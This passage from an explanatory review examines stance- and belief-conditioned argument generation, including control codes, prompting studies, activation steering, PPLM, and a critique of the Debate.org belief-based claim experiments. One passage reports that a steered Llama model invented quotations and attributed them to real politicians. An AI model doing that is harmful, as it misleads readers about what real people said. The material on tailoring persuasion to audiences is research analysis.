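| Scheme only | 65% | 79% |
| Both | 78% | 83% |
| Both, with a template | 80% | 83% |

The stance code clearly helped. The case for the scheme code is weak, because the model trained without it produced the right scheme as often as the model trained on scheme codes alone. The facts may largely determine the scheme. A difference of four percentage points is also only two examples out of 50. Schemes are hard to recognise, too. When Saha and Srihari tested an evaluator on 30 arguments with known schemes, its answers matched the labels 53 percent of the time.

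Some of ArgU's errors show that its control over stance was shallow. When it was asked to argue for abortion from the facts "reproductive health and rights" and "stop people from having abortions", it generated an argument that banning abortion is an important step toward reproductive rights. For the con side, it generated an argument that a ban does nothing for those rights. Saha and Srihari suspect that the model had learned to link the con stance with negation and ignored the "stop" in the input.

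### From codes to instructions

Training a model with control codes requires a dataset with the desired features, and the resulting model is restricted to the codes in that dataset (*Topical Language Generation using Transformers*, 2021). When Schiller and colleagues gave their model a topic outside the eight it was trained on, it repeated the input nonsensically. They considered this a safety feature because it made the model less useful for spreading fake news. Adding a topic meant retrieving documents, labelling them and training again.

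Prompting removed both the restriction and the safety it provided, because the user of a chat model can name any topic, side and aspect in ordinary language. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies". This prompt has the same three parts as a control code, but no one had to train a model on it.

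They ran such prompts through 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, which gave about 74,000 passages, a third for a position, a third against it and a third neutral. For every combination of model, language and topic, they placed the passages on a scale from con to pro. Pro passages scored higher on average than con passages in 94.9 percent of the combinations, but a randomly chosen pro passage scored higher than a randomly chosen con passage only about 79 percent of the time. Some of the overlap between pro and con passages may come from the scale, which a small classifier learned from only 20 passages at a time.

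Outright refusals were rare. Amayuelas and colleagues verified 790 refusals, about 1 percent of the passages, and four of the models refused at most once in 6,720 requests. Unequal help was more common. A judge model compared pairs of pro and con texts and found that 14.5 percent helped one side more, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. The imbalance was in the same direction in all 11 models, but its size is uncertain because another judge model found only about 3 percent of pairs uneven.

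### Whether current models hold the stance they are given

A user may want a mild argument rather than a fierce one. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances, and asked for an argument of up to 100 words. A fresh copy of the same model then read the argument and picked the stance it expressed. The table shows the percentage of arguments for which the picked stance matched the assigned one, for three of the models on 112 propositions.

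| Model | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2 | 59.9 | 80.0 | 16.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6 | 14.7 | 70.3 | 13.6 | 98.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.7 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 64.2 | 51.5 |

GPT-5.4 almost always kept a strong stance when asked for one, but almost never kept a mild one. It argued for the opposite side in only 1.8 percent of all cases, compared with 18 percent for the much older GPT-3.5-turbo. But it turned a mild stance into a strong one in 33 percent of all cases. Since only two of the five stances are mild, about 82 percent of the requests for a mild stance produced a strong one.

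When an argument seems to take the wrong stance, the error can lie with the model judging it rather than the model that wrote it. Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition that the use of AI should be abandoned. When GPT-5.4 was told to disagree mildly, people read its arguments as mild disagreement, but another copy of the model read them as strong disagreement. When it was told to agree mildly, the majority of readers judged that all 20 arguments disagreed, so in that case the model had written arguments for the wrong side. These results cover only one proposition, and an unusual one for an AI model to argue. Liu and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes mistook cautious arguments, which acknowledge the other side, for opposition. Hedging is a normal part of good argument, so a model used to check stance may misjudge good arguments.

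Asking GPT-5.4 to review its work as an impartial third party, and giving it more time to reason, raised the average preservation rate from 59 to 78 percent. Most of the gain came because the model exaggerated less. Results for neutral texts got slightly worse.

An assigned stance is harder to maintain in a long exchange. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of mostly small models debate 20 topics for 20 turns, with one assigned to support and the other to oppose. After each turn, the models filled in a questionnaire about their own stance. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models moved towards neutral in both roles, and GPT models assigned to oppose sometimes became supportive. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout. The questionnaire is an indirect measure of what the models argued, since a model could report a softer view and still argue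 its side.

One likely cause is that each debater keeps reading the other side's case. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), the average stance of the model Command R was −0.38 on a scale from −2 to 2. It rose to 0.39 when the model read supporting arguments and fell to −1.04 when it read opposing ones. Developers can try to prevent such movement with instructions, such as the prompt in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) that forbids debaters to concede or abandon their stance. Those debaters were still more persuasive when their side matched the model's own belief, so a model may argue less persuasively for a side it doesn't believe, even if it never abandons that side.

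### Steering from the inside

A developer with access to a model's internals can also change its stance without altering the prompt or the weights. At each layer of the network, the text so far is represented by a long list of numbers, called activations. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes activation steering as changing these numbers while the model generates. In its simplest form,

h′ = h + α × w

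where h is the list of activations, w is a direction that separates two kinds of text, and α sets how hard to push. PPLM, the method used for belief-based generation in 2021, also adjusts activations, but it computes a new adjustment as it goes along.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a partisan direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Tam trained a simple classifier to predict the party of a tweet's author from the activations, and used its weights as the direction. At layer 18 of 32, a random Republican tweet scored higher along this direction than a random Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time.

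Pushing the model's activations in one direction made it complete "Medicare for All would" with praise for a "more equitable and effective" system, while pushing them in the other direction gave "a nightmare for taxpayers". On a $15 minimum wage, the model described a study showing gains for 41 million workers when pushed one way and a study showing a cost of $1,200 per family when pushed the other.

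The control was rough. On repealing Obamacare, the model opposed repeal whichever way Tam steered it, and only the sources it cited changed. It also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians who would plausibly have said such things. Removing the partisan direction did not reliably make the text neutral. The Medicare sentence then called the policy "a step back for patient care".

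Other work suggests that this holds for more than one method. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shifted models' political leaning in several languages by changing the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a network that relate tokens to each other. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that training a chat model to sound neutral leaves its partisan structure intact.

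### The same side for different reasons

Suppose two people oppose nuclear power, one because reactors are expensive and the other because they might melt down. A stance code alone doesn't distinguish between them. But a cheaper reactor could win over the first person and not the second. Someone who wanted to change their minds would need "nuclear energy PRO cost" for the first and "nuclear energy PRO accident" for the second.

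Aspect codes can therefore handle this case if somebody already knows which aspect matters to whom. The code cannot supply that knowledge, because an aspect describes a text rather than a person's beliefs. Even an aspect like "cost" is ambiguous, since one opponent may want lower taxes while another may want the same money spent on wind farms, and an argument that reassures one could annoy the other. A partisan direction gives even less control, because it changes a model's positions, tone and sources together and cannot be adjusted for why a person holds a view.

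A person's views on other topics can help tell these opponents apart. Someone who also opposes government spending on health care and railways probably objects to the cost, while someone who campaigns for stricter rules on chemicals probably worries about accidents.

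## Belief-based conditioning, from stances to words

Alshomary and colleagues built their task on this idea. The generated claim has to be relevant to a given topic and match a representation of the audience's beliefs. If the topic is whaling and the audience is an environmentalist, "whaling is a sport" meets only the first condition and "pollution must stop" meets only the second. They limited the task to single claims, rather than whole arguments, to keep it simple.

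Unlike a control code, the extra input describes a person rather than a text, so the system has to work out which side and which aspect would suit that person. The definition doesn't specify how to represent beliefs. Alshomary and colleagues represented them as people's stances on popular controversies, and built two quite different models that take those stances as input.

### Beliefs from Debate.org profiles

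The editors of Debate.org kept a list of the 48 most controversial topics, called the *big issues*, which included abortion, the death penalty, gay marriage and affirmative action. Users could state a stance on each in their profiles. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation*, collected 78,376 debates from ten years of the site, with the profiles of 45,348 users. Alshomary and colleagues worked from an earlier release of the same collection.

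Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, tested whether a person's stances indicate their broader beliefs by training a simple classifier to predict users' ideology from their stances on the big issues alone. Among 740 users who called themselves conservative or liberal, it was right 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 57.7 percent for always guessing the more common label. Among 1,501 Christians and atheists, it was right 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.7 percent for the same baseline.

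So a person's stances reveal a lot about their general outlook, at least if they identify with one of two opposing camps. Stances reveal less about the person's reasons, because the profile records only which side they take on each issue. Alshomary later called this kind of audience model "reductionist" and pointed out that a person can identify as a liberal and still hold conservative stances on some issues.

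For the experiments, Alshomary and colleagues kept users who had written at least three arguments and stated a stance on at least one big issue. This left 5,189 users, who had written on 27,419 topics. The task is to generate claims, which are shorter than users' posts, so they scored every sentence of each argument with a claim detector and kept only the highest-scoring one. This produced 51,470 claims, about ten per user and fewer than two per topic.

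Two annotators checked the detector on 100 arguments, and in 81 both accepted the chosen sentence as a claim on the topic. Their agreement score was 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so they often disagreed about which sentences to reject. If the same rate holds across the training set, several thousand of its 41,288 claims are doubtful.

The researchers split the data by topic and held out about a tenth of the claims for testing. Every user appears in the training set, so the test covers new topics but no new users.

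### A stance vector for a sequence model

The first model turns a profile into a list of zeros and ones, the user vector U, with one position for each of the k big issues:

U ∈ {0,1}ᵏ

A small neural network then compresses it:

V = σ(W_U · U)

W_U is a table of weights that the model learns in training, with one column for each issue. The multiplication adds up the columns of the issues marked 1, and σ is a fixed function applied to each number in the result. V has 16 numbers, however many issues there are.

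V goes into a *sequence-to-sequence* model, an older design that was common in machine translation. Its encoder and decoder are both LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one word at a time while updating a running memory. The encoder processes the topic, and its final memory becomes the decoder's starting point. The decoder then generates the claim, with V as additional input. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the author's real claim more probable, given the topic and the author's stances. If supporters of environmental protection write about pollution more often than other people do, the model can learn that connection.

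Alshomary and colleagues adapted this design from a chatbot that learned a separate vector for every speaker. In their version, people with identical stances share a vector, and the model can write for someone new if given that person's stances.

The drawback is that the model, unlike GPT-2, had no pre-training beyond a set of word vectors, so it had to learn to write from these 41,288 claims. Noise from the claim detector also mattered more here, because the sequence model learned directly from the detector's output.

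### What a zero means

According to Alshomary, a one in the vector stands for pro and a zero for con. But Debate.org offered five options: pro, con, no opinion, undecided and not saying. A user needed only one stated stance to be included in the data, so some vectors could have had many positions with no defined value.

The user vector has one position per issue, and each position holds either a one or a zero. A user who supports environmental protection and leaves the other 47 issues blank therefore gets the same vector as one who supports environmental protection and opposes the other 47. A zero also adds nothing to the sum W_U · U, so the model can treat opposition to abortion only as an absence of support, the same way it treats a blank answer.

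The paper elsewhere calls the input "one-hot encoded", which might mean that the program used separate positions for pro and con. Separate positions would solve the problem, but they do not fit the definition of U.

Durmus and Cardie had already used an encoding that avoids this confusion. They represented each issue with four numbers, for pro, con, no opinion and undecided, and set the one that applied to 1 and the others to 0, so 48 issues took 192 numbers. They also excluded anyone who had answered "not saying" on any issue, which reduced the data but meant that a zero never stood for a missing answer.

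The definition of the second model, which represents beliefs as words, has a similar gap. It assigns a user the pro vocabulary for an issue if the user's stance is pro "and the con bag-of-words otherwise". Read literally, this rule would give abortion opponents' vocabulary to a user who never mentioned abortion. The researchers probably skipped blank issues in practice, since their whaling example lists only stances the user holds.

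### Turning stances into a list of words

The second model uses the GPT-2 that Alshomary and colleagues had fine-tuned on args.me. GPT-2 has no input for a stance vector, so they translated each person's stances into a list of words. For example, someone who is pro abortion is probably "pro choice", so "choice" and "right" are good candidates for that person's list. The list is called a *belief-based bag-of-words*, a "bag" because word order does not matter.

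To build the lists, they searched args.me for each big issue and took the pro and con arguments from the top 60 results. They also drw 100 arguments at random from the whole corpus for comparison. They then identified words that are unusually common on each side of an issue, using a method that Lin and Hovy developed in *The Automated Acquisition of Topic Signatures for Text Summarization* to find the typical vocabulary of a subject.

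The method compares two hypotheses about a word. Under one, the word is equally common in the relevant texts and the others. Under the other, its frequency differs. The score is twice the logarithm of how much better the second hypothesis explains the counts. If a word occurs a times in one text and b times in another of the same length, the score is very nearly

2 × [a ln(a/e) + b ln(b/e)], where e = (a + b)/2

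Here e is the word's expected count in each text if it were equally common in both. The full formula also has terms for all the other words, but these hardly change the result when the word is rare.

If "choice" occurs 20 times in a 10,000-word text of arguments for abortion and 2 times in a 10,000-word text of random arguments, then e is 11 and the score is 2 × [20 ln(20/11) + 2 ln(2/11)], or about 17. If "decision" occurs 12 times in the first text and 3 times in the second, e is 7.5 and the score is about 5.8. Alshomary and colleagues discarded words that scored below 10, so they would keep "choice" and discard "decision", even though "decision" is four times as common in the arguments for abortion as in the random ones.

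Lin and Hovy had used a slightly stricter cutoff of 10.83, which a word unrelated to the subject would exceed by chance about once in a thousand times. The score ignores direction, so a word that occurs 2 times in the relevant text and 20 times in the other also gets 17. Anyone building a list therefore has to check that each word is more common in the relevant text.

If a word qualified for both the pro and the con list of an issue, it stayed only in the one where it occurred more often. The researchers then kept the 25 highest-scoring words on each side. A person's bag is the union of the lists for that person's stances:

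U_bow = W₁ ∪ W₂ ∪ … ∪ Wₙ

Each stance contributes up to 25 words, so a person with three stated stances gets up to 75 words and a person with all 48 gets up to 1,200. Alshomary and colleagues did not tune the cutoff or the 25-word limit, because they had no correct word lists to tune them against.

The choice of comparison text is a weakness of this procedure. The method scores pro arguments against random arguments rather than con arguments, so it finds words typical of the issue more than words typical of a side. Suppose "fetus" occurs 60 times in the arguments for abortion, 50 times in the arguments against, and once in the random arguments. It scores about 74 for the pro list and 61 for the con list, and goes in the pro list because 60 is more than 50. Comparing the two sides directly would give it a score of about 0.9, which is no evidence of a difference.

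The words for the abortion topic show some of this. The pro side's words included "option", "mother" and "right", but also "murder" and "illegal". That is understandable, since people who defend abortion often have to deny that it is murder, and a word count leaves out the denial. The con side's words included "sanctity" and "conception", but also "getting" and "doubles".

Words like "doubles" probably come from the small number of texts. Alshomary and colleagues had at most 60 arguments per issue to divide between the two sides, so one long post with an unusual vocabulary could easily put several words on a list. Lin and Hovy had the same problem with solar power, for which they had 59 relevant documents. Their ten highest-scoring single words included "mazda" and "iridium", the name of a satellite phone project.

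### How a word list changes the next token

Once the bag of words is complete, the system must make GPT-2 write like someone who uses those words. Alshomary and colleagues did this with PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues developed at Uber AI and elsewhere and described in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). Forcing the words into the text would produce nonsense, particularly since most of them concern issues other than the topic.

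PPLM starts from Bayes' rule. If x is a text and a is a property the text should have, then

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x)

An ordinary language model already provides p(x), the probability of the text. The other factor, p(a | x), only measures how well the text fits the property, and a very simple model can estimate it. A developer can therefore change the property without retraining the language model.

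For a bag of words w₁ to wₖ, the judge is

log p(a | x) = log (p[w₁] + p[w₂] + … + p[wₖ])

where p[w] is the probability that the language model gives to w as the next token. The score is high if the next token is likely to come from the bag. Because the formula adds the probabilities before taking the logarithm, one word that fits is enough, and the other words in the bag can remain improbable. (Alshomary and colleagues describe the score as a sum of log-likelihoods, which would be a different quantity, but they ran Dathathri and colleagues' code.)

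To see how this score steers a text, suppose a model has written "whaling is a" and only five tokens can follow. The bag contains "cruel", with probability 0.05, and "harmful", with probability 0.03, so its share of the probability is 0.08.

A language model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The *gradient* of the bag's score is the direction of change in the logits that raises that score fastest. If S is the bag's share and p is a token's probability, the gradient is p/S − p for a token in the bag and −p for any other token. For "cruel", that is 0.05/0.08 − 0.05 = 0.575. The table shows the probabilities after adding the whole gradient to the logits, a step of size 1.

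| Next token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sport | 0.40 | −0.400 | 0.34 |
| tradition | 0.30 | −0.300 | 0.28 |
| cruel (in the bag) | 0.05 | +0.575 | 0.11 |
| harmful (in the bag) | 0.03 | +0.345 | 0.05 |
| another token | 0.22 | −0.220 | 0.22 |

The bag's share doubles to about 0.16, but "sport" is still the most likely word. A second step raises the share to about 0.30 and a third to about 0.45, by which point "cruel" has overtaken "sport".

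"Cruel" gets a larger push than "harmful" because it was more probable to begin with. This weighting limits the harm from a long, mixed bag of words. If the person's bag also contains "conception" from the abortion list, that word gets almost no push after "whaling is a" because the model gives it almost no probability there. The weighting doesn't filter out words that fit the sentence but have the wrong connotation. "Right" could naturally follow "whaling is a", so someone's stance on abortion could nudge the model towards calling whaling a right.

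### Moving the history instead of the logits

The example simplifies PPLM by changing the model's logits directly, whereas PPLM changes the model's history. As a model like GPT-2 processes a text, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and takes information from their values. The stored keys and values make up the history, H. The model predicts the next token using only H and the latest token.

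PPLM adds a change ΔH to the history, which starts at zero and grows with each update:

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

Here g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH) with respect to ΔH, which gives the direction in which to change the stored numbers to make words from the bag more likely. The step size α scales each update, and dividing by a power of the gradient's length, ‖g‖, keeps the updates at a manageable size. Dathathri and colleagues typically made 3 to 10 such updates before each token. The model then recomputes its next-token probabilities from H + ΔH, draws a token and repeats the whole process for the next one, which takes much more computation than ordinary generation.

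In the table, only words in the bag receive a positive push. A changed history can also raise related words outside the bag, because the model continues as if the earlier text had been more about the bag's subject. In one of Dathathri and colleagues' samples, GPT-2, steered towards science, wrote about a "question" that had puzzled "philosophers" and only then used "laws", the first word from the bag. For belief-based generation, a person's list therefore does not need to contain every word the person might use.

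Pushed too far, the model would repeat words from the bag without making sense. PPLM has two safeguards against this. One is a penalty, included in the same gradient, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered distribution p̃ and the original distribution p:

KL = Σ p̃ log(p̃ / p)

The sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the whaling example, it is about 0.04 after one step and 0.54 after three. Dathathri and colleagues multiply it by 0.01, so the penalty is small compared with the gain from raising the bag's share.

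The other safeguard mixes the two distributions just before the model draws a token:

final probability ∝ p̃^γ × p^(1−γ)

This γ is a separate setting, usually between 0.8 and 0.95. At 0.9, the mixing would reduce the bag's share after three steps from about 0.45 to 0.40. It also makes a token less likely if the original model gives it almost no probability, however well the token fits the bag.

### How well PPLM controls a topic

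Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on seven topics, including science, religion and the military, each with its own word list. They gave GPT-2 twenty neutral openings, such as "The issue focused", and human annotators judged whether each continuation was about the intended topic. PPLM raised the share of on-topic texts from 11.1 percent to 46.9 percent, while average fluency fell only from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

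Generating several texts and keeping the one that best fit the bag raised PPLM's rate further, to 51.7 percent. The same selection without PPLM reached only 15.8 percent, presumably because the unsteered model rarely wrote about the topic at all. PPLM with selection also did slightly better than CTRL, the much larger model trained on control codes (56 against 50 percent in a direct comparison). Raising the listed words' probabilities directly, as in the table above, reached 35.7 percent, against 47.8 percent for PPLM, which supports the decision to change the history instead.

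These results show that PPLM can change what a text is about. Controlling the belief a text expresses requires more than controlling its topic, since "abortion is a right" and "abortion is not a right" contain the same word from the bag. To control sentiment, which also depends on more than the topic, Dathathri and colleagues replaced the bag with a small classifier trained on film reviews. Human judges found the requested sentiment in 73.7 percent of the texts generated with PPLM and selection, compared with 19.3 percent for plain GPT-2.

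A classifier trained on the two sides of each big issue might therefore have identified beliefs better than a word list. But anyone can read a word list and remove the bad entries, which is difficult with a classifier's weights. Word lists are also easy to combine for any set of stances.

### The speaker's beliefs and the listener's

Both models represent a person's beliefs, but the person can have two different roles. In the data, the person is the author. Each example pairs an author's stances with a claim that the same author wrote, and a model trained on such pairs estimates

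P(claim | topic, author's stances)

The word list for each stance likewise contains the words people use when they argue for it, so both methods imitate what a believer would say.

The stated motive is to reach a believer who listens. For this, a system would have to find the claim with the highest

E[attitude after − attitude before | claim, listener's stances]

which is the expected change in the listener's attitude. Nothing in the training pairs measures it, because they contain no listener.

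The difference is clearest when the listener already has a view. Suppose the listener supports the death penalty. Someone imitating the listener would write a claim in favour of it, which the listener already accepts. An abolitionist would need a claim against it that builds on something else the listener believes, perhaps that the government is wasteful and makes mistakes. Neither of the 2021 models has an input for which side the claim should take, so a user could not ask for such a claim. With PPLM, a user could start the prompt with "the death penalty should be abolished because" and steer the rest with the listener's vocabulary, but Alshomary and colleagues set a different task.

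Alshomary relies on an assumption: "We consider each user here equivalent to a specific audience." This is reasonable when the listener has no firm view on the topic. An environmentalist who has never thought about whaling may well find other environmentalists' reasons convincing.

Debate.org's debates offer some evidence for the assumption, since voters recorded their stance before and after reading. Durmus and Cardie took debates on religion between people of different religious ideologies, such as a Christian and an atheist, and looked at voters from either group who had changed their stance. Using only which debater shared the voter's ideology, they could predict who had convinced the voter 65.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.1 percent for always guessing the more common winning side. The best language features did equally well, and combining the two gave 66.4 percent.

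People seem to move towards speakers who share their outlook, but the effect in this test is modest. It also concerns speakers rather than claims. A Christian voter may trust a fellow Christian's argument because of who makes it, but a reader has no such reason to trust a language model.

The votes could have supported a model of listeners. A researcher could pair each voter's stances with the arguments that changed that voter's mind and train a generator on those pairs. The data would be noisy, because a vote covers a whole debate and does not identify which claim changed the voter's mind. But it would include a reaction from the person whose beliefs the model receives.

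Later researchers have mostly described the 2021 work by its motive. *Overview of AI-Debater 2023* (2024) summarises it as tailoring arguments to an audience's beliefs. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, cite it as an example of research that models the audience's beliefs and overlooks the communicator's. The method itself comes closer to modelling the communicator's beliefs and overlooking the audience's.

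Velutharambath and colleagues also give a reason for caution about the authors' side of the data. They asked 164 people to write texts in German that would convince a reader of a given statement, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and only afterwards asked whether the writers believed it. In 643 of 1,031 texts, the writers had argued for something they did not say they believed. Because the writers were told what to argue, the same proportion can't be assumed for Debate.org. But a debating site also attracts people who enjoy arguing, and some may take a side for practice. A model trained on their claims would then learn the wrong connection between beliefs and words.

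Recent systems put beliefs into the prompt, where it is simple to state whose they are. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), each prompt has a section headed "Your Beliefs", which lists statements with a score for how strongly the model should hold them. These beliefs are still the speaker's, and a separate instruction tells the model to move the other party towards a particular belief. The 2021 models could not represent strength of belief, because their stance vectors used a one for both a mild supporter and a fanatic.

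*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* separates the two roles more fully. The researchers measured a model's own beliefs outside the debate, then asked it to choose a side with the aim of persuading a judge, sometimes giving it a description of that judge. An experimenter can therefore vary either the speaker's beliefs or the description of the listener while holding the other fixed.

Imitating a believer and persuading one also require different tests. To measure *belief match*, or how well a claim imitates a believer, a researcher can show people the claim and ask what its author probably believes. To measure *persuasive effect*, the researcher has to show the claim to people who hold the beliefs and compare their attitudes with those of a control group. Alshomary and colleagues measured only belief match for the claims from these models.

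## Whether the generated claims carried the beliefs

Alshomary and colleagues tested in three ways whether the generated claims matched users' beliefs. They compared each claim with the one the user had written, trained a classifier to guess users' stances from the claims, and asked crowd workers to do the same. Adding beliefs helped only a little, and in the crowd test GPT-2 did slightly worse with a person's beliefs than without them.

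### Overlap with the user's real claim

BLEU and METEOR, two standard machine translation scores, measure how many words a generated text shares with a reference text, here the user's real claim. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of generated words that also occur in the reference. BLEU-3 also counts matching two-word and three-word sequences. METEOR also matches synonyms and words with the same stem, and it gives more weight to how much of the reference the generated text covers.

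Suppose a user writes "whaling is cruel to animals" and a model generates "whaling is a cruel practice". Three of the five generated words match, so BLEU-1 is 60 percent, but the two texts share no three-word sequence. "Whaling is not cruel to animals" would get 83 percent on BLEU-1 even though it means the opposite of what the user wrote.

| Model | BLEU-1 (%) | BLEU-3 (%) | METEOR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
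| Sequence model, no beliefs | 18.2 | 0.44 | 16 |
| Sequence model with stance vector | 18.4 | 0.46 | 16 |
| GPT-2, no beliefs | 9.6 | 0.26 | 8 |
| GPT-2 with word list | 12.0 | 0.16 | 11 |

GPT-2's gains on BLEU-1 and METEOR were statistically significant. Its BLEU-3 score fell, so the steered claims shared more single words with the real ones but fewer phrases.

The sequence model scored highest, but when the researchers read a sample of the output, they found GPT-2's claims more fluent and informative, and left the sequence model out of the human evaluation. They suggest that it scored well because it had trained on claims from the same dataset. If so, the scores partly measure how much a claim sounds like a Debate.org user's writing.

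GPT-2's gain could have a similar cause. The word lists come from debate-site arguments, so steering towards any user's list might bring the text closer to the way people debate. Generating each claim again with a different user's list would have tested this, but the researchers compared the steered model only with one that had no list.

### Guessing stances with a classifier

Alshomary and colleagues next tested whether the generated claims reflected the users' stances. For each of the 48 big issues, they took the claims generated for users who had stated a stance on it, trained a simple classifier on most of them, and used it to predict the users' stances from the rest. The classifier weighs words by how often they occur in a claim and how rare they are elsewhere, and ignores word order.

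Chance is probably 50 percent here. All 20 of the training and test set sizes given for the ten most common issues are even numbers, which suggests that the researchers used equal numbers of pro and con users. The average accuracy over all 48 issues was:

| Source of the claims | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Sequence model, no beliefs | 0.50 |
| Sequence model with stance vector | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, no beliefs | 0.50 |
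| GPT-2 with word list | 0.54 |
| The users themselves | 0.52 |

With the word list, GPT-2 improved on its baseline for 33 of the 48 issues, while the sequence model improved for only 21. Results varied a lot between issues. Steering raised GPT-2's accuracy from 0.48 to 0.58 on abortion but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.45 on gay marriage. Some of this variation is noise, since the test set for environmental protection had only 86 claims, which gives a sampling error of about 5 points.

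The most important number is the 0.52 for human claims. These users held the stances in question, yet the classifier could barely detect those stances from their own writing. Either a claim on one topic rarely reveals its author's view of another, or the classifier is too crude to pick it up. In both cases, the test cannot establish that a generated claim fails to express a belief.

The classifier test can't establish that a claim succeeds, either. GPT-2's score of 0.54 does not mean that it expressed users' beliefs better than they did. The steering method makes words from a person's list more likely, and the classifier counts words. If "sanctity" appeared slightly more often in claims written for opponents of abortion, including claims about video games, the classifier could use that difference even though readers would learn nothing about abortion from the claims. A score of 0.54 is low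 for a test that suits the method so directly. One reason may be that a full profile produces a list of up to 1,200 words, of which only 25 depend on the user's stance on any one issue.

### The quality of the word lists

Two of the researchers sorted the words for the ten most common issues by hand. Both did three of the issues, with moderate agreement (0.45), and one did the rest alone.

| Judgement | Pro lists | Con lists |
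| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant to the issue | 14% | 36% |
| Relevant, but typical of the other side | 10% | 2% |
| Relevant, but fits both sides | 36% | 34% |
| Relevant and on the right side | 34% | 26% |
| Very relevant and on the right side | 6% | 2% |

About 40 percent of the pro words and 28 percent of the con words worked as intended. In a list of 25, that is ten pro words and seven con words. The pro-abortion list included "goes" and "homemade".

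These figures may still be too high. Alshomary gives "fetus" and "mother" as examples of words on the correct side for supporters of abortion, but opponents often use both words too. For the crowd study, the researchers also made a cleaned version of each list, keeping only the words they had judged relevant and on the correct side.

### Why most claims could not be tested

A crowd worker can't sensibly infer a person's stance on abortion from a claim about whether aliens exist. The researchers therefore took the 200 most frequent topics in the test data and rated how closely each one related to the ten most common issues. Of the 2,000 topic-issue pairs, 97.4 percent were unrelated.

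That leaves about 52 pairs. In 0.7 percent of all pairs, the topic and the issue were the same, as with "gay marriage should be legalized" and gay marriage. In 0.8 percent, a stance on one would probably affect a stance on the other, as with killing domestic abusers and the death penalty. In 1.1 percent it might, as with morality and abortion.

Even if every related pair involved a different topic, about three quarters of the topics would be unrelated to all ten issues, though some may be related to one of the other 38. The researchers could only test the system where a connection existed, so the crowd study doesn't show how it handles the typical topic on the site.

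### What readers could tell

The final sample had 90 cases, 30 for each degree of relatedness. Three crowd workers saw each claim with its topic and the big issue, and either guessed the author's stance on the issue or said they could not decide. The majority answer counted. The last column below leaves out the undecided cases.

| Claims | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Right, among decided cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
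| GPT-2, no beliefs | 44% | 34% | 22% | 56% |
| GPT-2 with automatic word list | 37% | 32% | 31% | 54% |
| GPT-2 with hand-cleaned list | 45% | 26% | 28% | 63% |
| The users' own claims | 42% | 30% | 28% | 58% |

With 90 cases, each percentage in the first three columns has a sampling error of about 5 points, and the difference between two of them has an error of about 7. The system as designed did 7 points worse than GPT-2 without beliefs, which could easily be chance. The hand-cleaned version beat GPT-2 without beliefs by one point, or about one case. Among decided cases it led by 63 percent to 56, but those percentages are based on only 60 to 70 cases each, and the gap is again within the error.

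Readers guessed right 56 percent of the time for GPT-2 without beliefs, even though the model had no information about the user. Popular opinions could explain this. If most users support environmental protection and most generated texts on a topic sound environmentalist, many claims will match their user by chance. A model that is given the user's beliefs should therefore be judged against 56 percent rather than 50.

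Alshomary and colleagues mix two kinds of percentages when they discuss these results. Their 45 percent for the hand-cleaned lists is a share of all cases, while their 63 and 68 percent for particular degrees of relatedness are shares of decided cases. This affects their conclusion that both steered versions did better than the baseline, with 59 and 68 percent, when topic and issue were probably connected. The baseline's share of decided cases is 64 percent, so only the hand-cleaned version did better.

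Crowd workers also rated how informative each claim was about its topic, from 1 to 3. The average was 1.8 for GPT-2 without beliefs, 2.1 with the automatic list, and 2.0 for both the cleaned list and the human claims. Most of the gain came from topics with a probable connection to the issue, where the automatic list raised the score from 1.9 to 2.5. When topic and issue were the same, the score fell from 2.5 to 2.3. Alshomary suspects that expressing a stance more clearly makes a claim less informative, but the 0.1 difference between the automatic and cleaned lists is weak evidence for that.

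### Successes and failures

The claim against whaling is the clearest success. Readers correctly identified its intended author as a supporter of environmental protection.

When asked to write for an opponent of abortion, the system using the automatic list wrote that abortion should be legal because "it's the woman's body". With the cleaned list, it called abortion murder and said it should be illegal, with a few exceptions. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in the automatic list. They may be right, but the model draws its words at random, so a single pair of outputs can't show it.

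In another case the topic was "should murder be legalized?" and the user supported the death penalty. The system wrote that abortion should not be legal because it kills a baby. Readers could not tell the author's stance on the death penalty. Alshomary and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the evaluation, since the claim did reveal a stance on abortion, which they had not asked about. But the system also failed at the task, which requires a claim on the given topic. The steering seems to have moved the text from murder to abortion.

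### Noisy lists or uninformative stances

The abstract of the published paper attributes the "low effectiveness" of the approach to noise in the automatically generated word lists. If noise is the main problem, cleaning the lists should help on every topic, and a system with good lists should clearly outperform one given no beliefs.

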